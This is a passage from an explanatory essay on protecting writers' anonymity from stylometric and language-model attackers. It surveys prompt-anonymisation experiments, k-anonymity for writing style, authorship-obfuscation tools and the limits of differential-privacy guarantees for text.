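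Beyond that, the comparison gets weaker. Software can round a window's width and height without changing the page's text, but it can't round a text's measurements of style one by one, because replacing a single word changes many of them. A text also contains choices that no measurement of style covers, such as which flaw in a paper the reviewer noticed and which earlier work they compared it with, and a rewrite that preserved the meaning would preserve those choices. If the rewrite removed only some of the author's habits, the rest might be easier to notice against the standard prose around them, as with the Mac that reports its system as Windows.

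Shared defaults carry over better. A rewriting tool could give every user the same model, instructions and settings. Letting one user ask for a friendlier tone and another for shorter sentences would split the crowd, just as the choice of padding did. But Tor Browser applies its defaults automatically, while writers can edit the tool's output before publishing, and each edit could bring back a habit the tool had removed. Preventing edits would make the tool safer but less pleasant to use, and Dingledine and Mathewson's argument suggests that it would then attract fewer people.

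They had already faced a version of this problem with Mixminion, an anonymous email network. Email programs format attachments in different ways, so a message can reveal which program its sender uses. Forcing everyone to send plain text would have removed these differences, but it would have driven some users away and led the rest to invent their own ways of sending pictures. Mixminion standardised what it could, warned users about risky file types and banned nothing. They justified this partly by arguing that some differences would remain anyway. In their example, nobody is likely to mistake Alice's messages about astronomy in Amharic for Bob's about botany in Basque.

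That example also shows why a large crowd is harder to assemble for writing. Anyone who joins Tor gives some cover to people they have nothing in common with, because the relays hide what each of them is reading. A new user of a rewriting tool gives cover only for texts they could plausibly have written. A thousand botanists would do little to hide the author of a detailed complaint about one hospital's night shifts, however well the tool disguised its style. Having many kinds of users still helps, because it keeps use of the tool from being suspicious in itself. But each text also needs a group of people who know the same things as its author, and sometimes no such group exists.

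### An experiment with the network identity removed

People who use chatbots through anonymous services are already in the position of Tor users who type revealing text. Cryptography can hide a prompt (the text a user sends to a model) from the company that runs the model, but current methods are either very slow or limited to certain models or providers. Several businesses therefore offer a simpler service that forwards customers' prompts after removing names, account details and internet addresses, so the model provider sees the text but not the sender.

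Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, tested how well this works. They imagined a provider that has old conversations from named accounts and wants to know which of those customers are now writing anonymously. An honest middleman removes all identifying data, including message timing. Some of the middleman's users have never had an account with the provider, so the provider should match them to no one.

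The researchers analysed only the users' messages from two collections of real conversations. WildChat contains 172,509 conversations by 25,357 users of OpenAI's models. Pham and colleagues told these users apart by a scrambled internet address and browser details. SWE-Chat contains 3,989 conversations between 146 software developers and AI coding agents. Personal details had already been filtered out of both collections, and the researchers also removed file paths, web addresses and project names from SWE-Chat. They kept only its English conversations because anyone writing in another language would have been trivial to identify. The users' text was short, with a median of 45 words per conversation in WildChat and 58 in SWE-Chat.

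They treated the most recent quarter of each collection as anonymous and gave the attacker some or all of the rest with identities attached. The main attack used a Google model to turn each conversation into an embedding, then compared it with the embeddings of known users' conversations. If the match wasn't close enough, the attack classed the writer as unknown.

Pham and colleagues counted a known user as identified if the attack correctly matched at least one of that user's conversations. They set the threshold so that the attack wrongly matched any conversations for no more than 10% of unknown users. With recent data, the attacks based on embeddings identified about 50–75% of known users in the coding collection, compared with at most 5% for random guessing. In WildChat, they identified up to about 10%, compared with at most 1% for random guessing. The attacks did worse when the known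 conversations were older. More known conversations didn't always help, because they also increased the number of candidates.

The provider could also group anonymous conversations by author without knowing any names. The groupings were scored from 0 to 1, combining what share of the conversations in a group were by the same person with what share of that person's conversations the group included. The best methods scored about 0.45–0.6 for the coding conversations and 0.4–0.5 for WildChat, while simple baselines scored 0.1–0.3. A provider can therefore still link some conversations by the same person after account details are removed.

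### Why rewriting the prompts barely helped

Pham and colleagues then tried four ways of altering the prompts. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how much of the original content each version kept.

| Defence | What it does | Content kept, coding | Content kept, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAnonymity's scrubber | Replaces names with placeholders and neutralises distinctive wording | 4.8 | 4.8 |
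| StyleRemix | Rewrites every prompt in a formal register and the active voice | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| DP-MLM | Replaces words at random, within a mathematical privacy limit | 1.6 | not reported |
| PromptEmbad | Adds a message designed to make the conversation seem to be about another topic | 5.0 | 5.0 |

None of the defences substantially reduced the share of users identified. DP-MLM made the coding conversations unintelligible, but the attack still identified 40–50% of the users. PromptEmbad, which the researchers invented, was the best at preventing the provider from grouping conversations by author. But they acknowledge that a provider who knew about it could look for the added message, and presumably delete it.

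This is partly because a user counts as identified if the defence fails on just one of their conversations, and users in the coding collection have 27 on average. This scoring is demanding, but it follows the same reasoning as Tor's entry guards.

The other likely explanation is subject matter. Embeddings of this kind capture what a text is about as well as how its author writes. A developer working on a payment system in March may well still be working on it in April, and their requests would still be about payments after StyleRemix had made them formal. Pham and colleagues conclude that defences need to deal with meaning as well as surface style. Their experiment didn't separate subject matter from style, so it doesn't show whether rewriting hid the users' styles, but it does show that a provider may not need style to recognise users.

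The coding result also comes from only about 30 known users, so 50–75% means roughly 15 to 23 people. The WildChat result covers 500 to 1,500 known users, depending on the test, but would be less useful to an attacker. Suppose an anonymous service has 1,000 users with accounts at the provider and 1,000 without. At the same threshold, the attack would correctly identify up to about 100 of the account holders and could attach a wrong name to as many as 100 of the users without accounts. About half the names could be wrong, even before counting account holders the attack mistook for each other. The same calculation for the coding collection gives 500 to 750 correct identifications and up to 100 wrong names.

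A determined provider might do better than these figures suggest. The attack on the altered prompts looked for the closest match, and didn't train on the output of each defence as an adaptive attacker would. But when the researchers asked language models to choose among the leading matches, the early results were no better than with the simpler methods.

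## Can k-anonymity be defined for writing style?

Tor Browser sorts its users into buckets, but the Tor Project doesn't promise that each bucket holds a minimum number of people. K-anonymity, a rule from database research, does set a minimum. Hospitals and census offices often publish records about individuals, and removing the names isn't enough to hide who they are. Wang cites an estimate that gender, date of birth and postcode together single out 63% of the US population. An attacker who finds those three traits next to a name, such as in an electoral register, can look for the matching record in the published data.

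In 1998, Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed k-anonymity as a remedy. A table is k-anonymous if each record matches at least k−1 others on every trait an observer could use to identify someone. Publishers usually achieve this by making the traits less precise and leaving out the most unusual records. Here are six invented hospital records, with k = 3:

| Age and ZIP code | Released as | Diagnosis |
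|---|---|---|
| 23, 02139 | 20–29, 021xx | Asthma |
| 26, 02141 | 20–29, 021xx | Diabetes |
| 28, 02138 | 20–29, 021xx | Broken wrist |
| 41, 02142 | 40–49, 021xx | Depression |
| 44, 02139 | 40–49, 021xx | Depression |
| 47, 02141 | 40–49, 021xx | Depression |

An attacker who knows that a neighbour is 26 and lives in 02141 can narrow the released records to three, but no further. The diagnosis stays exact because medical researchers want to study it, and because the rule assumes that the attacker doesn't already know it.

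### Six authors and two habits

To apply the rule to writing, one can treat measurements of style as the identifying traits, and what the text says as the equivalent of the diagnosis. A tool would sort authors into groups of at least k and alter their texts until all the texts in a group had the same measurements. Take six colleagues who differ in the length of their sentences and their use of semicolons, again with k = 3:

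| Author | Words per sentence | Semicolons per 1,000 words | Moved to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 1 | 13 and 1 |
| Ben | 13 | 2 | 13 and 1 |
| Cara | 14 | 0 | 13 and 1 |
| Dev | 24 | 9 | 25 and 9 |
| Ella | 25 | 8 | 25 and 9 |
| Finn | 26 | 10 | 25 and 9 |

Each group's target is the average of its members. An attacker who knows everyone's habits, but can measure only these two, can tell which group an author belongs to and then has to guess among its three members, so the effective set size is 3. Knowing exactly how the tool works doesn't help, because the tool gives every member of a group the same target.

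The members of these groups already write alike, so nobody has to change by more than one word per sentence or one semicolon per 1,000 words. With k = 6, everyone would have to write 19-word sentences with 5 semicolons per 1,000 words, a style unlike any of theirs, and Ana's sentences would become more than 50% longer.

Short texts can't match every rate of semicolon use. A 300-word review with one semicolon has about 3.3 per 1,000 words and a review with none has 0, so no review of that length can have exactly 1 per 1,000. The tool would have to set a whole number of semicolons for each group and make every review in the group contain that many.

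### Habits that aren't on the list

Now suppose that Ben always writes "definately". The tool measures only sentence length and semicolons, so it doesn't correct the misspelling, and anyone who has seen it in his emails can pick him out of the three. The effective set size falls from 3 to 1. *Privacy in Social Media* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that a few such spelling errors could be enough to tell whether two texts have the same author.

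Adding spelling to the list would protect Ben, but there would always be another habit to add, and each one makes the groups harder to form. Even if every habit were a simple yes or no, 33 habits would allow about 8.6 billion combinations, more than the number of people alive. The classifier that Narayanan and colleagues built in 2012 used about 1,200 measurements. A tool would have to change many of each author's measurements by a large amount to make three authors match on all of them.

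A language model has no fixed list of traits. When Fable 5.2 recognised a story by Joyce Carol Oates, the clues in its answer included menacing speech without quotation marks, which a designer probably wouldn't think to measure. Nobody can check that k texts match on unlisted traits. Only identical texts, such as review forms made up entirely of tick-boxes, are certain to match on everything. For free text, k-anonymity can cover only a stated set of measurements, and an attacker who uses others may still find the author.

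### Failures that carry over from tables

Even a complete list would leave some problems that database researchers already know about. In the hospital table, all three people in their forties have depression. An attacker who knows that a colleague is 44 can't tell which record is the colleague's, but learns the diagnosis anyway. In 2006, Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed a condition called l-diversity, which in its simplest form requires each group to contain at least l different values of the sensitive trait. The group in their forties has only one, so the table fails even for l = 2.

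With writing, the sensitive trait may belong to the authors as well as the text. If Ana, Ben and Cara all sit on a union's organising committee, an employer who traces a complaint to their group has learned enough to punish the union. Grouping people by similar style probably makes such shared traits more common, since people of the same age or with the same first language often write alike. A tool could deliberately put people with different traits in each group, but it would then have to change each text more.

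Background knowledge can also identify an author even when the rule is satisfied. If the complaint describes a meeting that Ana and Cara missed, a reader who knows this can tell that Ben wrote it, however well his style matches theirs.

A third problem arises when the same person appears in more than one release. Say the tool groups Ben with Ana and Cara in March and, after staff changes, with two newcomers in June. If an attacker can tell that one person wrote both complaints, perhaps because the second refers to the first, they can identify Ben as the only person in both groups.

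### Tools that borrow other people's habits

In *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity* (2006), Kacmarcik and Gamon described a method in which an author seeking anonymity first lists the people an attacker would suspect, such as co-workers or others who have published on the topic. They tested the idea on the Federalist Papers, which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in the 1780s. Scholars once disputed who wrote 12 of the papers but now generally credit Madison. Kacmarcik and Gamon imagined Madison trying to hide that he wrote them, with Hamilton as the only other suspect.

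Their program found the word whose frequency best separated the two men and noted the frequency at which the attribution switched from one to the other. It then set that word aside and repeated the process. For one paper, it suggested adding six uses of "upon" and removing nine of "on", among other changes. Adjusting the frequencies of 13 words and the semicolon took about 14 changes per 1,000 words and led five different classifiers to attribute all 12 papers to Hamilton.

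Kacmarcik and Gamon changed only the word counts, so there are no edited papers to read. Their 14 adjustments also leave out "whilst", which Madison used where Hamilton almost always wrote "while". "Whilst" appears in six of the 12 papers, and a reader who knew about the habit could still have recognised Madison in those.

A more thorough test, called unmasking, also detected Madison's authorship. It trains a classifier to tell two sets of texts apart, removes the words the classifier relied on most, and repeats. If one person wrote both sets, accuracy falls quickly, because only a few superficial habits separated them. When Kacmarcik and Gamon compared the altered papers with Madison's known ones, accuracy still fell quickly, though less quickly than with the originals. Adjusting a longer list of 35 items made Madison harder to detect, but required about 25 changes per 1,000 words.

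Pushing Madison's papers towards Hamilton is also different from hiding him in a group of two. If the papers were k-anonymous, the classifiers would not favour either man, but they attributed the papers to Hamilton with high confidence. With only two suspects, an attacker who knew about the tool could reverse that result and identify Madison.

McDonald, Afroz and colleagues (2012) introduced Anonymouth, a program that hides a writer among more people, in *Use Fewer Instances of the Letter "i"*. *Anonymouth Revamped* (2013) explains that the writer supplies the document, some earlier writing and samples by at least three other authors. The program clusters the authors' values for each stylistic feature, picks a target for each, and suggests edits until a classifier no longer recognises the writer.

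K-anonymity requires a text to match the others on all the traits together. The program clusters each feature separately, so giving each cluster a minimum size doesn't guarantee k-anonymity. In the six-author example, the program could steer someone towards 13-word sentences and nine semicolons per 1,000 words. Three people have roughly the first habit and three have roughly the second, but nobody has both.

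The choice of target is a more serious weakness. Anonymouth favours clusters that are large and far from the writer's usual value, so the target depends on the habit it is supposed to hide. A rule that always chose the farther cluster would give long sentences to Ana, Ben and Cara and short ones to Dev, Ella and Finn, and an attacker who knew the rule could undo the swap. Le, Safavi-Naini and Galib (2015), in *Secure Obfuscation of Authoring Style*, exploited this weakness in a test with ten candidate authors. Their attack placed the true author among its top two suspects for 14 of 32 documents, or 44%, compared with 20% by chance.

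Le and colleagues proposed choosing the targets at random. With random targets, a similar attack placed the true author in the top two for only 3 of 20 documents, which is no better than chance. However, the attack measured only the nine features the participants had been adjusting, such as sentence length and readability, so the result is weak evidence of protection against an attacker who measures other features. The protection also depended on the comparison group. When the researchers replaced the ten reference authors with ten new ones, the classifier's probability for the true author rose for every document tested.

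Users did all this editing by hand. In the 2012 study, 80% of participants successfully anonymised their documents against a fixed set of authors and a limited set of features. Le and colleagues' participants took 17 to 20 minutes to edit 500 words. An early version of Anonymouth told users to include more or fewer of particular character sequences, which its developers later said had made it "completely unusable". *ER-AE* (2019), a paper on automatic rewriting, calls Anonymouth impractical because the user has to collect two sets of reference documents.

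### Moving everyone to the middle automatically

Karadzhov, Mihaylova and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Being Average*, automated the editing and treated all writers as one group. Their program measures features such as sentence length, punctuation and the share of function words, and pushes each towards an average taken from a training collection and four old books, including *War and Peace*. It joins sentences with words like "and" or "yet" if they are too short, and inserts common mistakes if the spelling is too good. It then adds random changes, such as switching between British and American spelling.

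In a 2016 competition, the program reduced the performance of 44 authorship verification systems more than either rival did. But the text it produced was often ungrammatical or conspicuous, and it didn't always bring measures of style to their targets. The share of function words started at 0.52 and overshot the target of 0.50, ending at 0.45. Karadzhov and colleagues later limited the size of each change to prevent this.

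Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Style Pooling*, used language models to work out a common style. They wanted to stop employers from inferring an applicant's age or race from their writing, so they pooled large groups, such as teenagers and adults, rather than individuals. They trained a separate model on each group's writing and combined the models in two ways. The "intersection" version averages the probabilities the models give a whole sentence, which favours wording that most groups share. The "union" version takes the lowest probability at each word, and in practice it mixed in habits from every group.

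The first test used restaurant and business reviews, split at random into three sets, with five different common words misspelled in each. The intersection version corrected 99% of the misspellings, and a classifier could then tell the sets apart no better than chance. The results on real blogs were much weaker. A classifier that distinguished teenagers from adults was right 64.7% of the time on the original sentences and 64.2% after rewriting, where guessing would get 50%. The strongest setting lowered its accuracy to 59.8%, but also cut the variety of words in the text by more than two-thirds.

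Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick suspect that the classifier was relying on subject matter, which their method tries to preserve. The problem of unlisted traits would lead us to expect this contrast between the two tests. The planted misspellings were the only systematic difference between the sets of reviews, while real teenagers and adults differ in many ways. Even perfect pooling by age would hide only whether a teenager wrote the text, not which teenager wrote it.

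### SEAMS: rewriting within a cluster of similar writers

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, wanted universities to be able to share students' forum posts with researchers. Such posts lose much of their value if they stop sounding like students, so a single average style wouldn't do. Their system, SEAMS (style-conditioned ensemble aggregation with multi-channel synthesis), rewrites each post in the style of a cluster of similar posts. It works in six steps:

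1. A small language model summarises the post in bullet points, using a prompt designed to keep the meaning and drop the style.
2. Another model makes a template of the post by replacing its academic content with labelled blanks. The connecting words, hedges and punctuation stay, to preserve the structure.
3. Software turns the posts into embeddings that reflect style more than topic, and groups similar ones into clusters. One university's posts formed 14 clusters, including brief, polite requests for help and essay-like discussions of readings.
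4. The system finds the 20 posts in the same cluster that are closest in style and divides them into five sets of examples. All the posts by any one student go into the same set.
5. A larger model writes five candidate versions. It gets the same summary and template each time, but a different set of examples.
6. The system limits the size of each candidate's style embedding, averages the five, adds random noise to the average and releases the candidate closest to the result.

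Because of the split in step 4, each student's examples can influence only one of the five candidates, and step 6 tends to reject a candidate that is unlike the rest. This protects the students who supplied the examples, but it does much less for the student who wrote the post, because that student's summary and template go into all five candidates. The template also keeps some of the author's function words and punctuation. Li and colleagues report no attribution results for a version without the template, so it isn't clear how much the template reveals about the author.

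The researchers tested SEAMS on 10,074 academic questions from a large US university, 29,604 posts from Stanford's online courses and 10,000 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The attackers had other posts by every candidate and ranked all the candidates as possible authors of each rewritten post. One attacker used a general style embedding, another used function words, punctuation and similar features, and the strongest used LUAR, a neural network trained to recognise authors.

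A post scored 1 if its author came first in the ranking, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third, and so on. Li and colleagues averaged these scores and divided by the average that random ranking would give, so 1.0 means no better than chance. These are the results for LUAR:

| Method | How it rewrites the post | University (6,231 candidates) | Stanford (10,626) | Stack Exchange (5,702) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
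| None | Original post | 70.3 | 200.1 | 123.5 |
| SEAMS | As described above | 35.5 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| SEAMS-1 | One candidate, using all 20 examples | 34.5 | 94.8 | 57.8 |
| ESA | Uses examples only to choose among versions written without them | 27.3 | 83.8 | 51.9 |
| ZS-CS | Summary and template, no examples | 22.2 | 80.5 | 50.8 |
| DP-Prompt | Paraphrase with added randomness | 21.2 | 53.6 | 30.0 |

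SEAMS cut the attacker's score by half or slightly more, which still left it far above chance. The ratios to chance are high partly because chance is so low with thousands of candidates. Ranking 6,231 people at random gives an average score of about 0.0015, so SEAMS's ratio of 35.5 corresponds to a score of about 0.05. LUAR's first guess can't have been right more often than that, so the effective set size for the university posts is at least 19. The same calculation gives at least 12 for Stanford and 11 for Stack Exchange. But LUAR dates from 2021 and compared the rewritten posts with unaltered ones. A frontier model or an adaptive attacker might do considerably better.

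Two simpler methods, DP-Prompt and ESA, hid authors better than SEAMS against all three attackers on all three collections, although some of the differences were small. This is probably because SEAMS picks examples close to the author's own style. On the university posts, its output scored 92 out of 100 for similarity to the style of the original, while ESA, ZS-CS and DP-Prompt scored between 55 and 67. Li and colleagues also asked 24 students which of two versions "sounds more like it was written by the same person" as the original. The students chose SEAMS over its rivals about two-thirds of the time, which makes it useful for building a realistic dataset but a poor choice for a whistleblower.

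The more elaborate parts of the design made little measurable difference to privacy. Generating five candidate rewrites instead of one lowered the attacker's score in six of the nine comparisons, usually only slightly, and removing the noise had no clear effect. Choosing the most typical candidate did filter out some poor rewrites.

The SEAMS versions kept almost all of the original subject matter. In a further test, Li and colleagues limited the candidates to students in the author's own style cluster and added an attacker that compared the meaning of posts. On Stack Exchange, this attacker scored 14.9 times chance on the original questions and 14.2 times on the SEAMS versions, while LUAR's score fell from 12.5 to 7.3 times chance. The other methods didn't reduce the meaning-based score by much either.

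A SEAMS cluster is therefore not a k-anonymous group, because the system does not check that a released post could equally have come from k−1 other students. Li and colleagues also claim no formal differential privacy guarantee. SEAMS releases text written with the private examples, unlike the method it adapts, which releases only text written without them. Li and colleagues advise anyone who needs a guarantee to use a differentially private method, which mathematically limits how much the output can reveal about the input.

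## What does differential privacy guarantee for a text?

K-anonymity protects a text only against attackers who measure the traits on a particular list. Differential privacy makes the published version partly random, which limits what anyone can learn from it about the original, whatever they measure and however much they already know.

Suppose a conference asks each reviewer a yes-or-no question. Software on the reviewer's computer sends the true answer three times out of four and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is three times as likely from a reviewer who meant yes as from one who meant no. Nobody can be sure what a particular reviewer meant, but the organisers can estimate how many meant yes.

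Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the general rule in 2006 for databases held by a trusted organisation. An anonymous writer needs a stricter version, local differential privacy, which adds the randomness before the text leaves the author. Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023), in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, define it with a condition that amounts to this:

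Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = z]

M is the randomising tool, x and x′ are any two inputs, and z is any output. The two inputs must produce z with probabilities within a factor of e^ε of each other, where e is about 2.718 and ε is the privacy budget. In the conference example, the factor is 3, so ε is about 1.1. At ε = 0, the output would not depend on the input. When the inputs are texts, this requirement applies to every pair, even a glowing restaurant review and a rejection of a physics paper.

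### From texts to authors

The definition concerns texts, but a limit on naming authors follows from it. Suppose that k people are equally likely to have written a review, and that the attacker even knows what each of them would have written. The attacker sees the output z. If the true author's text had a probability p of producing z, each of the other k−1 texts had a probability of at least p/e^ε. The attacker's probability for the true author is p divided by the sum of all k probabilities, so it can't exceed

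e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

Dividing one by this figure gives the smallest possible effective set size, measured by min-entropy. The last column uses the number of ICML reviewers in 2020.

| ε | Highest possible probability, 100 authors | Smallest effective set size, 100 authors | Highest possible probability, 3,342 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 37 | 0.08% |
| 3 | 17% | 5.9 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 60% | 1.7 | 4% |
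| 10 | 99.6% | 1.0 | 87% |

In a crowd of 100, differential privacy guarantees an author strong protection at ε = 1 but almost none at ε = 10. A larger crowd allows a larger ε, but the allowed ε grows slowly with the size of the crowd. The upper limit on an attacker's chance of identifying the author passes 50% when e^ε exceeds k−1, where k is the number of people in the crowd. This happens at an ε of about 4.6 for 100 authors and about 23 for everyone alive.

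The attacker may also suspect one person more than the others before seeing the text. At ε = 1, that person's probability of being the author could rise from 50% to 73%.

These figures are upper bounds. They assume the worst possible pair of texts, the most revealing output and an attacker who can calculate every probability exactly. Real attackers may be much less successful, so a tool with an ε of 1,000 may still hide its users. But they would have to rely on experiments for evidence of that, because an ε that large gives no meaningful guarantee.

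When ε is small, the bound gives a stronger guarantee than any experiment can, because it also holds against adaptive attackers and models that don't exist yet. No analysis of the output can extract more information than the output contains. The bound doesn't cover edits the author makes to the output, because they add new information about the original.

### Noise on each word

Early tools replaced one word at a time. MadLib, which Oluwaseyi Feyisetan and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks up a word's embedding, adds random noise to it, and substitutes the word whose embedding is nearest to the result. A smaller ε means more noise. When Utpala and colleagues ran MadLib on a restaurant review at ε = 8, a "seared tuna appetizer" became a "seared tuna dessert".

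MadLib satisfies only a relaxed version of the definition above, metric differential privacy, which replaces e^ε with e^(ε × d), where d is the distance between the two words' embeddings. With ε = 1, the probabilities of any given replacement for two near-synonyms at a distance of 0.5 would be within a factor of 1.6 of each other. For unrelated words at a distance of 5, the factor could reach 148. Scaling by distance lets the tool favour replacements with similar meanings, but it also makes an ε of 8 for MadLib incomparable with an ε of 8 under the strict definition.

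The guarantee for a whole text is much weaker than the guarantee for a word, because the privacy budgets for each word add up. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, tested MadLib on Yelp reviews with an average of 209 words. Their strictest setting was a budget of 1 per word, or about 209 for an average review. They also point out that word-for-word replacement reveals the exact length of the original.

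*ER-AE* applies the strict definition to whole texts. Its neural network compresses a text into a list of numbers and then writes a new text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step, it divides its vocabulary into a small set of likely tokens and a large set of the rest. It chooses a set at random, weighted towards the likely one, and then picks a token at random from that set.

The ER-AE paper proves a privacy budget of ε + ln s per token, where s is the size of the vocabulary. With 20,000 tokens in the vocabulary, ln s is about 9.9, so the total for a 100-token text is at least 990 however small ε is. Even for a one-token text, the proof would only limit an attacker's chance of identifying the author among 100 candidates to about 99.5%. ER-AE may still disguise style in practice, but this proof doesn't support the paper's statement that the method guarantees "one can hardly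 recover the original author's identity".

DP-BART, which Timour Igamberdiev and Ivan Habernal introduced in 2023, adds noise to a language model's internal representation of the text. They trained the model's decoder, which writes the output, to cope with the noise. Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues write in *DP-MLM* (2024) that such methods give stricter guarantees than word-level ones but make the text considerably less useful.

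DP-MLM goes back to replacing single words, but considers context. It hides each word in turn and uses a language model to fill the gap, with the original sentence as a guide. In the paper's example, "The cat sat on the mat" becomes "The kitten slept on the pillow". Without the original sentence, it becomes "A boy sat across the bench".

The paper tests privacy budgets from 10 to 250 per token. At 10, a classifier trained to recognise positive and negative film reviews scored 68.5% on the rewritten sentences, compared with 95.7% on the originals. At 100, it scored 86%. Even at 10, the strictest setting, a text with 20 replaced words would have a total budget of 200.

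A default setting in DP-MLM undermines the guarantee for authorship more directly, because it leaves common function words, such as "the" and "on", unchanged. Two texts with different function words can therefore never produce the same output, so the guarantee doesn't hold between them at any finite ε. If Pham and colleagues kept this default, it may help explain why DP-MLM protected the developers in their experiment so little.

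### Paraphrasing at a chosen temperature

Utpala and colleagues' own method, DP-Prompt, asks a language model to paraphrase the whole document, so it can also change the sentence structure. The randomness comes from the temperature, T, a setting that most language models already have. Before writing each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then picks one with probability proportional to e^(score/T). The model nearly always picks the highest-scoring token when T is low, and the probabilities become more equal as T rises.

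To get a guarantee, the tool must clip the scores to a fixed range, from b₁ to b₂. Changing the input document can then change e^(score/T) for any token by a factor of at most e^((b₂−b₁)/T). The sum of these values over the whole vocabulary, which the model divides by to get a probability, can change by the same factor. The two factors multiply, and they do so again for each of the n tokens in the paraphrase, so

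ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁) / T

For a paraphrase of 100 tokens with scores clipped to a range of 10, ε is 2,000 at a temperature of 1. Reducing ε to 10 would take a temperature of 200, and reducing it to 1 would take a temperature of 2,000. At a temperature of 200, the highest-scoring token is only 5% more likely than the lowest-scoring one, so the model would be picking words almost at random.

A range of 10 is already narrow for fluent writing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a temperature of 1, the model could never give its most likely token a probability above 31%, even where grammar allows only one choice. Raising that limit to 90% would require a range of 13, which would increase ε to 2,600.

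The proof also assumes that the model wasn't trained on the private documents and that it can pick any token in its vocabulary. Many systems limit the choice to the 40 or so most likely tokens, which breaks the guarantee. Utpala and colleagues ran their main tests on ChatGPT, which doesn't provide its scores, so they couldn't clip them. They argue that the guarantee still holds because a computer can store only finite numbers, which makes ε finite, but it could be enormous. They acknowledge that using ChatGPT also means showing OpenAI the original text, although local differential privacy is meant to avoid trusting anyone with it.

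### How well the tools hide authors

With budgets this large, only experiments can show whether the tools work. Utpala and colleagues took film reviews by ten IMDb authors and business reviews by ten Yelp authors, and had ChatGPT paraphrase them at a temperature of 1.5. The static attacker was a classifier trained on the original reviews, and the adaptive attacker was trained on paraphrases. A score of 1 means perfect identification, and random guessing would score about 0.1.

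| Attacker's score | IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Paraphrases, static attacker | about 0.45 | about 0.25 |
| Paraphrases, adaptive attacker | about 0.89 | about 0.73 |

The paraphrases kept the reviewers' opinions, since a classifier could tell positive reviews from negative ones as well as before. They did change the register, so that a place "perfect for a date" became a "splendid establishment for a rendezvous". DP-Prompt protected authors well against a static attacker, but most of that protection disappeared once the attacker had seen how ChatGPT changes each author's writing.

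Higher temperatures can defeat the adaptive attacker too. Utpala and colleagues tested this with Flan-T5, a smaller model whose scores they could clip. These are the results for IMDb:

| Temperature | Adaptive attacker's score | Score for telling positive from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1.25 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 1.75 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

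By the time the attacker could only guess at the author, the text no longer showed whether the reviewer liked the film. Yet the formal privacy budget was still huge. With a range of 10, a 150-token paraphrase at a temperature of 1.75 would have an ε of about 1,700. In this test the tool hid authors much better than its formal guarantee implies, but only from one kind of classifier.

At such budgets, a tool with a guarantee can perform worse than one without. In *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to disguise authors while keeping the meaning, with no mathematical guarantee. They tested it on Yelp and IMDb reviews by ten authors. A classifier scored about 0.5 at identifying who had written the reviews from the model's rewrites, and 0.66–0.67 from DP-MLM's. Their model also kept more of the meaning, by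 an automatic measure. A smaller ε would presumably have made authors harder to identify from DP-MLM's rewrites, but those rewrites would have kept even less of the meaning.

### Dividing the budget

A tool can divide a text's fixed total budget unevenly, for example by adding more noise to the most revealing words and less to the rest. Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes (2026), in *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution*, tested this with a version of MadLib that can replace short phrases as well as words. They combined five ways of dividing a text into phrases with six ways of dividing the budget, and ran each combination on two collections of reviews at three budgets, making 180 tests.

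These are the results for Yelp reviews by ten authors when every word got an equal share, averaged over the five ways of dividing the text:

| Total ε per review | Static attacker | Adaptive attacker | Telling positive from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 94% | – | 88% |
| 935 | 73% | 89% | 84% |
| 187 | 31% | 81% | 50% |
| 18.7 | 15% | 78% | 48% |

The 48% score in the bottom row is about what a classifier gets by calling every review positive, so the noise had removed all usable trace of the reviewer's opinion. Yet an attacker who trained on the tool's output could still usually name the reviewer.

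This is probably because this tool, like DP-MLM, leaves most function words unchanged. One customer's review contained the slip "They we great", presumably meaning "They were great". In one altered version this became "they we nice". The typing error survived because the software treated "we" as a pronoun and left it unchanged. Later in the same review, "but the text me a smaller window" became "but the attorneys me a car club". The new nouns make no sense, but the grammatical structure is still the author's. The budget calculation counts the unchanged words as using none of the privacy budget, although publishing a word unchanged gives it no protection. The stated totals therefore don't cover the whole text.

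Dividing the budget differently changed the results considerably. One method used YAKE, a program that finds keywords, to decide each word's share. At the lowest total on Yelp, the static attacker scored 58% and the adaptive attacker 89%, much higher than with equal shares. The method also kept more of the original meaning. Across all the tests, the best balance between privacy and usefulness came from dividing the text by grammar and setting the shares by how much attention a language model gave each word. But only 25 of the 435 possible comparisons between combinations were statistically significant. The more important result for anyone choosing a tool is that two texts with the same ε can differ greatly in how well they hide their authors.

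All these attackers chose among only ten people and usually had more than a thousand reviews by each, which made their task easier. They would do worse in a crowd of thousands. But they were also small classifiers, and a frontier model might detect habits they missed.

### Language models that reconstruct the original

Replacing words one by one leaves clues in the surrounding text. If a review describes a waiter, a menu and a "seared tuna dessert", a reader can guess that "dessert" replaced another word. Tong and colleagues had already shown that a language model could use such clues to reverse some replacements. In 2025, Meisenbacher and colleagues tried this with more capable models, including GPT-4o mini. Their attacker knows which tool the author used and with what privacy budget, runs three similar texts through it, and shows the model each original with its altered version. The model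 then tries to restore the target text.

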